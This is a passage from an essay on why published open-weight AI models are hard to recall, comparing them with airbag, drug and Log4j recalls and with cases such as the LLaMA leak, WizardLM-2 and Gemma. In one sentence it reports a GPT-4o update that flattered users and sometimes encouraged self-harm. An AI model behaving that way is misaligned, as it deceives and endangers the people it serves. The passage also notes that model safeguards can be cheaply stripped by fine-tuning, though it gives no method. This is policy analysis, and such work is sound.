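Incomplete lists are less useful. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to list at least a product's top-level components in an SBOM. In Google's analysis, most packages with the Log4j flaw had it further down, so a top-level list would have missed it. The hospital could still find it by checking each component's own list, but only if every developer in the chain had published one. The Board also found that existing SBOMs described components inconsistently and sometimes left out version numbers, which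 are needed to tell a flawed version of Log4j from a safe one.

Even a complete set of lists only helps people find the component. It doesn't give Apache a connection to the copies or make anyone install the fix. If an old program's supplier has gone out of business, its owner may learn exactly what is wrong with the program and still have no remedy except to stop using it.

### Orders to remove old products

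A government can make some owners act. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. On 17 December 2021, it ordered them to find their internet-facing software that contained Log4j. They had until 23 December to update it, apply another approved protection or take it off their networks, and until 28 December to report what they had done.

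In February 2026, CISA used the same power against products that had reached end of life. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-02 covers edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, that sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Attackers like these devices because they are always reachable from outside, and a maker that has ended support won't fix newly discovered holes. The directive works in stages:

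- Agencies must immediately update any device that is running unsupported software if its maker still offers a supported version and the update wouldn't disrupt critical work.
- Within three months, they must report which devices they have from a list that CISA maintains.
- Within twelve months, they must remove the devices on that list whose support has ended.
- Within eighteen months, they must remove the other unsupported edge devices they have identified.
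- Within two years, they must have a process for continually finding such devices.

The twelve-month deadline falls in February 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. But CISA's directive requires more than an end-of-life notice does. It makes agencies compile an inventory, which Microsoft only advises. A 2022 directive already made them scan their networks for devices every seven days. The new directive also requires owners to get rid of the product and report that they have done so, which gives CISA a count of what remains.

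CISA's order works like Australia's ban on registering cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, in that the owner can no longer choose to ignore the problem. CISA can give this order because the owners are a known group of agencies that have to obey it. CISA can only recommend that a dentist or a small manufacturer replace an old router, and they may not know how old the router is.

An agency's scan may also miss a device, such as a router that someone plugged in at a branch office years ago and forgot about. A device that isn't on the inventory won't be in the count of unsupported devices, so a report of full compliance would mean only that the agency had removed every unsupported device it knew about.

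### The books that Amazon deleted

A seller can retrieve a digital product most completely by deleting it from the customer's device. Amazon did this in July 2009 with certain editions of George Orwell's novels *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm*, which a company without the US rights had added to the Kindle store through a self-service system. When the rights holder complained, Amazon removed the books from the store, deleted them from customers' Kindle e-readers and refunded the price, as Brad Stone reported in the *New York Times*.

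Several features of the Kindle made this possible. Amazon had sold each copy to a named account and knew which devices belonged to it, so it had a complete list of holders. Amazon also paid for the Kindle's mobile connection, so most devices were online without their owners having to do anything. The device ran Amazon's own software, which carried out deletion instructions from Amazon's servers. Copy protection tied each book to the customer's own devices, so few people could have passed on a working copy.

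Customers therefore didn't need to read a notice or agree to anything. A Kindle with its wireless switched off would have kept the book until the owner switched it back on.

Many customers were furious, even though Amazon had refunded them. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, apologised and called the company's handling of the problem "stupid". Justin Gawronski, a student in Michigan, sued because his notes on *Nineteen Eighty-Four* were useless without the text. Amazon settled, agreeing to pay $150,000 in legal fees and to delete books from US customers' Kindles only in certain cases, such as when the customer consented, a court ordered it or the file contained harmful code.

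The settlement restricted when Amazon could delete books but did not remove its technical ability to do so. That ability depended on Amazon's control of the device as well as the file. If the books had been ordinary text files that any computer could open, Amazon could have removed them from its store and refunded the buyers, but it would have had to ask the buyers to delete their copies. A downloaded AI model is normally an ordinary file like this, so a developer that wanted to be able to delete it remotely would have to add something like an update channel and stop users from removing that channel.

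## What happens when a developer tries to withdraw a published model?

A developer can delete a model from a hub in a few minutes, but this doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded. The effect of deletion therefore depends on how far the file has spread and whether anyone can recognise it when it reappears.

### Where a model file goes

When someone downloads a model from Hugging Face, the program that runs it usually saves a copy of the files on that person's computer and loads them from there next time. The model then works without an internet connection. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a benefit for users, who can keep the same version for as long as they want, and as a risk, because outsiders can hardly monitor what a user does with a local copy.

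Not everyone who has the file can run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, needs at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, even when compressed, though small models run on an ordinary PC. The NTIA considers a model's size important to whether takedown requests work, because large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

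Someone with a copy can upload it to the hub again from another account, creating a mirror, or put it on an office network. They can also share it through BitTorrent, where no single company can take it down. The file stays available as long as the connected users have all its pieces between them.

Many copies have been changed, most often to make the model smaller. A model with 141 billion numbers takes up 282 gigabytes if each number is stored in 16 bits (two bytes). Rounding the numbers so that each fits into 4 bits, a form of quantization, cuts this to about 70 gigabytes, which a powerful desktop computer can handle. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. Among the most popular models, the share of downloads that went to quantized versions rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Three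 groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Many people therefore get a model from someone other than its developer, and deleting the original page doesn't remove those copies.

Some users fine-tune the model or merge it with another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can also remove the built-in safeguards from their copies.

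### What a download count measures

The most visible record of a model's spread is its download count. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts requests for particular files, by default a small configuration file rather than the weights. It also counts requests that only ask for information about the file without downloading it. The count therefore doesn't measure how many people have the model.

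Like the figures for Log4j, this count is a poor guide to how many copies are in use. Suppose an automated test requests a model's configuration file once an hour. In a 30-day month, it adds 720 downloads without copying the weights. If a company then downloads the model once and installs it on 500 computers with no internet connection, the page will show 721 downloads, and the hub will have no record of the 500 working copies.

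Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, had better data than the public counts. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Even then, old models had implausibly high numbers because automatic software kept downloading them. For instance, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloaded a small Meta model in its routine tests. To limit this distortion, the researchers often counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, and they still describe the results as a proxy for real use.

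The public download totals can also go down. A user who recorded the counts every day reported in a Hugging Face forum post, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, that some "all-time" figures were lower than the day before.

Developers can buy more detailed records. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes logs with the time of each request, the country and region it came from, and the software that made it. The logs identify the user only by a scrambled account number or internet address, which the developer can't unscramble. The developer can therefore see that two requests came from the same account but can't write to its owner. Hugging Face may have an email address for people who logged in, but anyone can download most models without an account, unless the developer requires registration.

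All these records end with the download. If the person who downloaded the file gives it to a colleague, neither the hub nor the developer has any record of the second copy.

### How to recognise a model file

Before a hub can remove other people's uploads of a withdrawn model, it has to find them. It can reliably find exact copies by comparing each upload's cryptographic hash with the hashes of the withdrawn files. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short code, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same code, even if someone renames it. Changing a single bit produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 code.

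The same check helps people who want the withdrawn model. On 26 April 2024, ethanc8 (2024) published *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, a list of copies of models that a team of Microsoft researchers had deleted, and warned that the copies might not be identical to the originals. Anyone who had saved the original hash could have checked by comparing it with the mirror's hash.

The weakness of a hash is that it depends on the exact file and not on what the model can do:

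| What someone does to the file | Do the model's numbers change? | Does the hash change? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies or renames it | No | No |
| Saves it in another file format | No | Yes |
| Compresses it by rounding | Slightly | Yes |
| Fine-tunes it | Yes | Yes |

Suppose two of a model's numbers are 0.2137 and 0.2094, and a compression program stores both as 0.21. The compressed model will usually give similar answers to the original, but its hash will be completely different. A developer could add the hashes of popular compressed versions to the list, but there are many formats and settings, and each combination produces another hash. Researchers are working on fingerprints that would still match after such changes.

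A hash also can't show whose copy a file is. If 10,000 people download a model, their files are identical and have the same hash. When one of those files turns up on a forum, the developer can prove which model it is but not which of the 10,000 people posted it. The hash works like a very reliable model number rather than a serial number, which would distinguish one copy from another.

### How large a model's family gets

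*Bolo* (2026), a study of broken models, collected 2,250,578 models from Hugging Face. Many of them are derivatives of other models. The most detailed study of how they are related, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, built family trees from data on 1.86 million models. It relied on a field where the person uploading a derivative can name the model it came from.

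One example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM that had 146 derivatives over several generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, thirteen by quantization and five by fine-tuning. Only two of those eighteen had derivatives of their own. If IBM had to withdraw Granite, a hub that blocked the hash of IBM's file would stop exact copies but miss the derivatives.

Most fine-tuned models are only one generation from the original model. The study found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. Its counts imply that about 21% of these fine-tuned models had a grandparent and about 6% a great-grandparent, although the longest lines reached nearly 40 generations. A developer could therefore find most of a model's declared descendants by searching for models that list it as their parent.

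But the trees contain only declared relationships. An uploader can leave the field empty, by accident or on purpose, and the derivative then looks like an unrelated model. Someone who knows that the original model has been withdrawn has a good reason to leave it empty. The study can't show how many derivatives are undeclared.

Information also gets lost between generations. Most models have a model card, a page that describes the model's purpose and known problems. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". A shorter card doesn't always omit something important, and the researchers didn't track individual warnings. But a developer that adds a safety notice to its own card can't expect it to appear on the cards of derivatives already published.

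The licence also changed between parent and derivative in 15% of 320,065 links, mostly from stricter terms to looser ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models required people to pass on its terms with any derivative and prohibited certain uses. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such prohibitions. The study compared licence labels and didn't assess whether anyone had broken an agreement, so some changes may have been legitimate.

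Models become even harder to trace once they are part of an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Licences written specifically for AI models carried over in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and had a recognisable licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's terms.

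In most cases, the label didn't show users that StarCoder's restrictions applied, but this doesn't mean that 314 developers broke the licence. An application's label may cover only its own code, and some applications download the model when they run instead of including it. The sample also leaves out the great majority of models, which don't declare their training data.

An earlier audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), looked for a simpler trace, the copyright notice that permissive licences require people to keep. Only 5.75% of the applications built on models with a complete notice had kept the notice. To find which applications used a model, the researchers had to search source code for commands that load it. A developer that withdrew a model could search public code the same way, but not the private code of companies, where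 Log4j was also hard to find.

### Attempts to take a model back

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta knew which researchers it had approved, but it had sent them all identical weights, so it couldn't tell from the leaked weights whose copy had leaked.

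Meta responded with copyright takedown requests. One led GitHub to remove llama-dl, a program that helped people download the leaked weights, in March 2023. Such requests could only make the model harder to find. By mid-March, a free program called llama.cpp could run a compressed LLaMA on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had fine-tuned the smallest version to create a model called Alpaca. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for public download, so it had less reason to pursue copies of the first.

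LLaMA had been circulating for weeks when Meta sent some of its requests, and a faster withdrawal might have worked better. Researchers at Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, a language model built on Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B, within hours of publishing it on 15 April 2024. In a post on 16 April, which Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output.

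By the time Microsoft deleted the model, several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. One of these copies, listed on Hugging Face as *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, later had 9,808 downloads in a single month. Another user published compressed versions, which were still online about eleven months later, judging by the dates on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*.

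The model also appeared under a different name. OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, began offering WizardLM-2 before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI explained in its *toxicity test results for wizardlm 2 8x22b* that it listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to replace it with better versions over time. OctoAI wasn't hiding the model, but a search of its catalogue for "WizardLM" could have missed it, just as a parent could miss a dangerous lounger sold under another brand.

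Microsoft may not have had a legal way to remove the copies. The compressed versions had the same Apache 2.0 licence as the original release, which lets anyone redistribute the material and can't be revoked for those who follow its terms. Microsoft might have argued that its researchers had no authority to publish the model, but it doesn't seem to have tried.

The team had skipped a test, but there was no evidence that WizardLM-2 was unusually dangerous. If it had been able to cause serious harm, the hubs might have removed the copies more willingly, and fewer people might have wanted to share them. But news of the deletion probably attracted people who would otherwise have ignored the model.

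A model that has been popular for years is even harder to withdraw. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face without publicly explaining why. Many programs downloaded the model from that page, so other people published copies. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking of models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025, an entry named "stable-diffusion-v1-5" comes second with 2.4% of all downloads, and another with "archive" added to the name has 1.1%. Automatic software probably accounts for many of these downloads, but they show how completely copies can replace a deleted page.

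Some people now copy models in case their developers withdraw them. The Hugging Face account *backups* stores other developers' models, including a component of VibeVoice, a speech generator that Microsoft released in August 2025. The following month, Microsoft disabled the project's code page and withdrew the larger VibeVoice model because people had used it in ways the company hadn't intended. The person who runs the backup account also maintains a copy of that model elsewhere on Hugging Face.

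### Gemma leaves AI Studio

In the autumn of 2025, Google removed its open-weight Gemma models from AI Studio, a website where developers can try out Google's models, but didn't withdraw the models themselves. US Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma had invented a criminal allegation against her and supported it with links to news articles that didn't exist. In a post of 1 November, quoted in TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*, Google explained that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, which the company had never intended.

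Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that developers could still use Gemma through Google's API. The weights also remained available to download. Google's measure was therefore closer to removing one way to access the model than to a recall.

The change was a reasonable response to the problem as Google described it. Someone who wants a quick answer about a politician is much more likely to type a question into a website than to download and set up a model. But the change didn't make Gemma more accurate, and anyone who already had the weights could ask the same question and get a similar answer.

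Blackburn (2025) made a similar objection in a letter to Google's chief executive on 19 November. Google had told her that all language models produced such inventions and that removing Gemma from AI Studio reduced the risk enough. She disagreed, and wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. That was almost certainly the number of downloads, since Google had announced 150 million downloads of Gemma models in May. The number of people is unknown but was probably far smaller.

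Google's licence for Gemma at the time allowed the company to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise" if someone broke the terms. Google could do this on its own website and API by blocking an account. A downloaded copy had no connection to Google, so the company would have had to find out who the user was, then ask them to stop or go to court.

### Switching off a hosted model

The operator of a hosted model can withdraw it without having to find any copies. Solaiman and colleagues note that the operator can block a user at any time. The operator can also replace the model or switch it off for everyone at once.

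Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT, and users found that the new version flattered them excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version within days, without users having to do anything. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which soon had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face. If this model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but everyone with the old one would have had to choose to replace it.

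Many programmers would probably be slow to replace a withdrawn model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines what programmers do when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announces that it will shut down a hosted model. Kim searched public GitHub projects for changes that replaced a retired model or service, and matched 3,933 of them to past shutdowns. After correcting for false matches, he estimated that programmers made 82% of the replacements after the shutdown date.

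Some of these programmers acted before their application broke. Two people who read a sample of the late changes classified 40% as repairs and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure. The study counts only replacements, so it misses projects that broke and were never fixed.

Longer notice seems to help programmers switch in time. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, programmers made 89% of the replacements late, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a full year's notice. The kind of work involved may explain part of the difference. Leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which takes planning, while replacing a model often means changing only the model's name.

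The shutdown of a hosted model takes effect whether or not anyone has read the notice. If these models had been files on the programmers' own computers, the applications would have kept working after the deadline, and many programmers would have had little reason to replace the models.

The operator's control over a model can also harm users. Kim found a dog-breed identification app that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared, because the programmer had written it to hide the error. In other projects, features had failed for weeks before anyone noticed. One reason to run a downloaded model is to avoid this risk.

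An operator can reverse a mistaken shutdown as long as it still has the model's weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the models it retires.

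## Which recall conditions does a copied model file fail?

People usually say that an open-weight model can't be recalled because its developer has lost control of it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) lists the "non-decommissionability" of open weights as a source of risk. The term covers both published models and models leaked in a security breach, because in both cases the developer no longer controls the copies or how people use them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adds that the developer also can't shut down the systems that other people build on those weights.

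Lack of control can only be part of the explanation. Carmakers don't control the cars they have sold either, yet they repair about six in ten of those they recall. Checking a model file against the seven recall conditions shows what else it lacks.

### Seven conditions, seven kinds of product

In this table, "met" means that a condition usually holds for most units, "partly" that it holds for some, and "missing" that it hardly holds. The ratings are judgements, and a few could reasonably be one step higher or lower. "Unsupported software" covers programs that no longer get fixes, as well as components that have no update channel, such as old copies of Log4j.

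| Condition | Vehicles | Consumer goods | Drugs | Supported software | Unsupported software | Hosted models | Open-weight files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Met | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Met | Partly |
| Holder records | Met | Partly | Met | Partly | Missing | Met | Missing |
| Contact | Met | Partly | Met | Met | Partly | Met | Partly |
| Compliance | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Met | Partly |
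| Working remedy | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Met | Partly |
| Count of what remains | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Missing |
| End to new supply | Met | Partly | Met | Met | Partly | Met | Partly |

Vehicles are rated "met" for holder records. Many records for the oldest Takata cars named the wrong owner, but records for newer cars are probably better. Drugs are rated only "partly" for identification because the lot number usually gets lost when a pharmacist fills a prescription. Incomplete holder records do little harm for software because a computer contacts the maker's server by itself, even if the maker doesn't know who owns it.

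The column for hosted models is favourable because users don't hold a copy of the model, so the company needs to act only on its own servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a recent example. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

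The shutdown worked, but it also affected customers the order didn't concern. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest that developers first release a model to a few selected customers, so that they can withdraw it with little disruption if it is faulty. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) argues that developers should prepare to remove a model quickly and to limit the harm from removing it.

The "met" for counting what remains also needs a qualification, because a company may know that it has deleted every copy of a hosted model and still be unable to prove it to anyone else. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training a large model involves many copies on different chips, and developers save many intermediate versions. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded all of them, someone might extract the weights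 through a side-channel attack, which uses physical signals such as a chip's power consumption to infer what the chip is processing. Such an attack would be easier for the developer than for an outsider, because the developer has the hardware.

Open-weight files don't fully meet any of the conditions. A hash identifies exact copies but not derivatives. An announcement reaches only the users who follow the news, a developer can offer a corrected version, and a hub can delete only its own copy. Holder records count as missing because even a developer that requires registration knows only who got the file from it directly. Such records were little help to Meta once LLaMA had leaked. The number of remaining copies is also missing, since a download count doesn't show how many copies exist.

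The table leaves out how easily a holder can copy the product and whether the holder wants to keep the hazard. This column differs from the one for unsupported software in only one cell, so judging by the ratings alone, a dangerous model would be only slightly harder to recall than an old version of Log4j. Missing records are not unusual either, since nobody has a list of toaster owners.

### One remaining copy can replace the rest

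Suppose 100,000 people each have one copy of a file. The developer asks them all to delete it, and each of them does so with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. Few recalls of any kind do that well. The average number of copies left is:

100,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 1,000

If these were airbags, the recall would have removed 99% of the hazard. The remaining 1,000 could still hurt people in the cars that had them, but no one could copy them.

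Any of the 1,000 people who still have the file can upload it for everyone else. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. People who deleted the file could then download it again, so the 99,000 deletions would matter only to the extent that people didn't want it back.

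If people do want to share the file, the important number is the chance that nobody has kept it. With *N* independent holders who each comply with probability *p*, this is:

chance that no copy remains = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*N*

For 100,000 holders and 99% compliance, the result is 0.99^100,000, a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros. To get an even chance that no copy remains, the developer would need:

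*p* = 0.5^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.999993

For a recall to have even a 50% chance of eliminating every copy, each holder would have to comply with a probability of about 99.9993%, or roughly one refusal in 144,000 requests.

The odds are much better for a small leak. If only 100 people have the file, 99% compliance gives a 37% chance that no copy remains, and about 99.3% compliance gives an even chance. *The Closing Window* similarly suggests that authorities might be able to stop the spread of weights that a developer shared with a limited group. But they would find it very hard to check that nobody in the group had made another copy, so they might succeed without knowing it.

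Real holders aren't independent, and they don't all have the same probability of complying. A new law might lead thousands of companies to delete the file at once, which would make a complete recall more likely than the formula implies. Differences between holders make it less likely. If 99,999 people are certain to delete the file and one has a 1% chance of doing so, the average compliance is above 99.999%, but the chance that no copy remains is 1%. The chance of a complete recall can never be higher than the chance that the least willing holder complies, whether or not the holders influence one another.

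This limit is stricter than the one on an ordinary recall, where the share of units corrected can't exceed the smallest factor. A car owner who refuses a repair lowers the carmaker's completion rate by only one car, but a single holder who refuses to delete a model file may defeat the developer's whole recall, because that person can still share copies.

A leftover copy of the model file does harm only if someone uses or shares it. A copy on a forgotten hard drive doesn't spread by itself, and most people who deleted the model because they thought it dangerous won't download it again. The harm the remaining copies can do therefore depends on who has them and what those people want.

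### Holders who want the hazard

Drivers want airbags that don't explode. Those who ignore a recall usually haven't heard about it, haven't understood it or find the repair inconvenient. Makers can address all three problems.

Someone who uses a model to cause harm wants the feature that the developer would like to remove, so a clearer recall letter won't help, and neither will a free replacement without that feature. There may be nothing to refund, since most open-weight models are free to download. Announcing the recall could make matters worse by helping such people find the model.

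Suppose 100 of the 100,000 holders want to use the file to hurt people. If everyone else deletes it, compliance is 99.9%, as high as in Australia's Takata recall. But the danger from deliberate misuse hasn't fallen, because all 100 people who want to misuse the file still have it.

Some users would ignore a recall. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Some people download these text models without malicious intent, because they find the original model's refusals annoying or study how safeguards fail. They wouldn't welcome a stricter replacement either, so more people would ignore a recall than intend harm.

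People don't need the skill to make a dangerous version of a model in order to get one. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run models as they find them, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. They are concerned about how these groups interact. One professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) write in *Open-Access AI* that a determined person could already remove a model's safeguards for less than $200. A developer recalling its model would therefore have to recall the versions without safeguards as well.

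The worst harms are still largely a future concern. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the free website software Drupal, found no public evidence as of July that an open-weight model had made mass-casualty attacks or similar catastrophes much easier. The essay favours open weights but predicts that some model eventually will.

A recall can work even when holders don't want to give up the product. Many people who misuse opioids don't want to stop, but each pill works only once, so pharmacies can eventually limit misuse by refusing to supply more. When the police confiscate a gun from an unwilling owner, there is one fewer in circulation. These measures work because nobody can make a second pill or gun by copying the first. A dangerous model is harder to withdraw because unwilling holders can copy it.

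### Defects that users want fixed

Many faults in a model don't benefit its users. A model might be biased against some job applicants, recommend the wrong dose of a medicine or have a security flaw that lets outsiders take over an application. Most companies and hospitals that run it would want the fault corrected, just as car owners would.

Suppose 1,000 clinics run their own copies of a model that gives wrong doses for children. The developer's notice reaches half of them, 80% of those install the corrected version, and it works in 95% of the clinics that install it. The share corrected is:

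0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.38

That leaves 620 clinics with the faulty model. A 38% correction rate is poor for a medical product but much better than the 6% for recalled consumer goods. (The clinic numbers are invented.) More importantly, the 380 corrections last. The clinics that deleted the file could get it again from one of the remaining copies, but they have no reason to want a model that gives wrong doses. For this kind of fault, as with faulty airbags, the remaining danger is roughly proportional to the number of copies still in use.

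People can still spread the faulty version by accident. A program may keep downloading the old model by name, as automated systems do with old versions of Log4j, and a derivative may contain the fault without anyone mentioning it. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few popular models, one flaw can make them all fail at once.

Public notice can help fix software that anyone can copy and change, such as Drupal. When someone privately reports a vulnerability, Drupal's security team keeps it secret until a fix is ready, because a public warning also informs attackers. The team then publishes the fix with a warning that tells site owners to upgrade. A model developer could likewise prepare corrected weights before announcing a fault. People with copies of the model would still have to read the warning and act on it, but the developer wouldn't need a list of them.

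A fault in a model may be harder to fix than one in ordinary software. A programmer who finds a bug in Drupal can read the code and often repair it. Nobel and colleagues point out that someone with only a model's weights can fine-tune it but can't retrain it from scratch without the training data. The source of a fault may also be unclear. Nobel and colleagues mention that some models overuse the word "delve", and outsiders can only guess why. Users may therefore need the original developer for a proper fix, much as they would with a hosted model, and the developer may have moved on or gone out of business.

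Installing the corrected version can also be expensive. A clinic that has fine-tuned the faulty model on its own documents has to repeat that work on the new one and test the result. Some clinics will reasonably decide that fixing a minor fault isn't worth the trouble.

The developer may also never learn about the defect. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning with harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* reports that standard tests often miss this, so whoever fine-tuned the model may not notice. The original developer can't see it either, because it doesn't know how people use their copies. A carmaker hears about faults from its dealers, but there may be no equivalent for a modified copy that someone made in an afternoon and passed to a colleague.

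A single problem can involve both kinds of holder. If a model turns out to be good at breaking into computers, most companies that use it for customer service would accept a version without that ability, provided it answered their customers equally well, but criminals would keep the old one. A recall could then reduce the chance that a company's chatbot attacks something by accident, but it would do almost nothing about the criminals. Reporting that 80% of users had switched would be useful for measuring the risk of accidents but misleading about the risk from criminals.

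### How far the objections go

One could reply that ordinary recalls, especially those of household goods, are also far from complete, yet people still consider them useful. It therefore seems unfair to demand that a model recall remove every copy.

This objection is correct for accidental defects. A notice that got a third of users to replace a faulty model would be worth sending, and would compare well with most recalls of cheap goods. The objection fails for deliberate misuse, because the benefit there isn't proportional to the number of copies removed. Deleting 61% of the copies of a dangerous model doesn't protect anyone from a person who still has one, whereas repairing 61% of cars protects the people in those cars even if the other owners do nothing.

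Another objection comes from MacCarthy (2026). *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban on models that fail a safety assessment would not be futile, because most people use whatever source is easiest. He writes that people would have to download such a model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and that a US ban can reach both. The model would still circulate underground, but ordinary companies would find it as unattractive as other things sold on the dark web. He compares the ban to laws against guns and child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

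MacCarthy is probably right about most users, including many who might misuse a model on impulse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers removal from hosting platforms a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though not for motivated ones who can find another copy. But someone who already has the file and suitable hardware needs neither a hosting platform nor a cloud company. MacCarthy acknowledges that US law can't easily reach users and data centres abroad, so he wants cooperation with China.

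His comparison with guns is also weaker than the one with illegal images, because people can copy images, as they can model files. Laws against such images make them riskier to own and harder to find, but don't let the authorities retrieve every copy. These laws are a good precedent for restricting access to a dangerous model, but not for recalling it.

The size of the model affects how much the easiest source matters. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. Most other people would need a cloud company to run them, which supports MacCarthy's argument. But a group that can afford the hardware can also afford a disk to store a one-terabyte file. Even casual users can run small models on an ordinary PC, without the cloud.

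Old models also fall out of use without a recall, because developers publish better ones every few months and most users switch. This should gradually reduce the harm from an accidental defect, except where a forgotten application keeps running the old model for years.

The replacement of old models by newer ones is less reassuring when the danger is misuse. A criminal doesn't need the latest model, only one that is good enough for the crime. If newer open models have the same dangerous ability, switching to them doesn't reduce the danger, and recalling the old model would achieve little anyway. If the newer ones are safer, the criminal has a reason to keep the old one, and the file will work as well in ten years as it does today, provided that someone can still run it. The danger may still decline because of changes elsewhere. For example, software makers may fix the kinds of security holes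 that an old model was good at finding. Tse and colleagues include such defences in what they call societal resilience, and point out that open models can help to build them. Whether defences improve faster than attackers do will depend on the danger, and a recall has no effect on it.

The comparison with hosted models has a weakness too, because someone could steal their weights. The operator could still switch the model off on its own servers, but the stolen copy would be as hard to retrieve as a published one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that stolen weights could be more dangerous than published ones, since the best closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation to protect. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

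The "met" ratings for hosted models therefore hold only as long as the company keeps its weights secure. According to the same report, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. (LLaMA leaked after Meta had given it to outside researchers.) A thief might also keep a stolen model private to avoid detection or keep an advantage over rivals. There would then be few copies, but people with bad intentions would have them. Better security can reduce the risk of uncontrolled copies of a hosted model, whereas uncontrolled copies of a published model exist as soon as the first people have downloaded it.

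## Could model files be made traceable or revocable?

Engineers and lawyers have proposed ways to meet several of the conditions for a recall that open-weight files lack. Some proposals would record who has a model or help people recognise it. Others would require updates in its licence or let the developer switch it off. Most must be in place when the model is released, so they can do little about copies already in circulation.

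### Registering the people who download a model

Developers on Hugging Face can "gate" a model, which means that people who want the files must agree to share their username and email address with the developer, according to the site's *Gated models* page. The developer can also ask for other details. This gives the developer a record of who has the files and a way to notify them directly, as in the most successful consumer-product recalls.

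An email address is a weak record, though. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the default for groups of gated models is to approve each request automatically once the user agrees to share contact details. A developer could ask for proof of identity instead, as banks do, but that would cost money and reduce users' privacy.

Hugging Face also grants access to individuals rather than organisations. If an engineer downloads a model for a hospital and then changes jobs, the recall notice may go to an inbox that nobody reads while the hospital keeps using the model. The access list leaves out anyone who got the file from someone else. If 10,000 people download the gated original and 5,000 others download a compressed version from another user's page, the developer can email at most two thirds of the holders.

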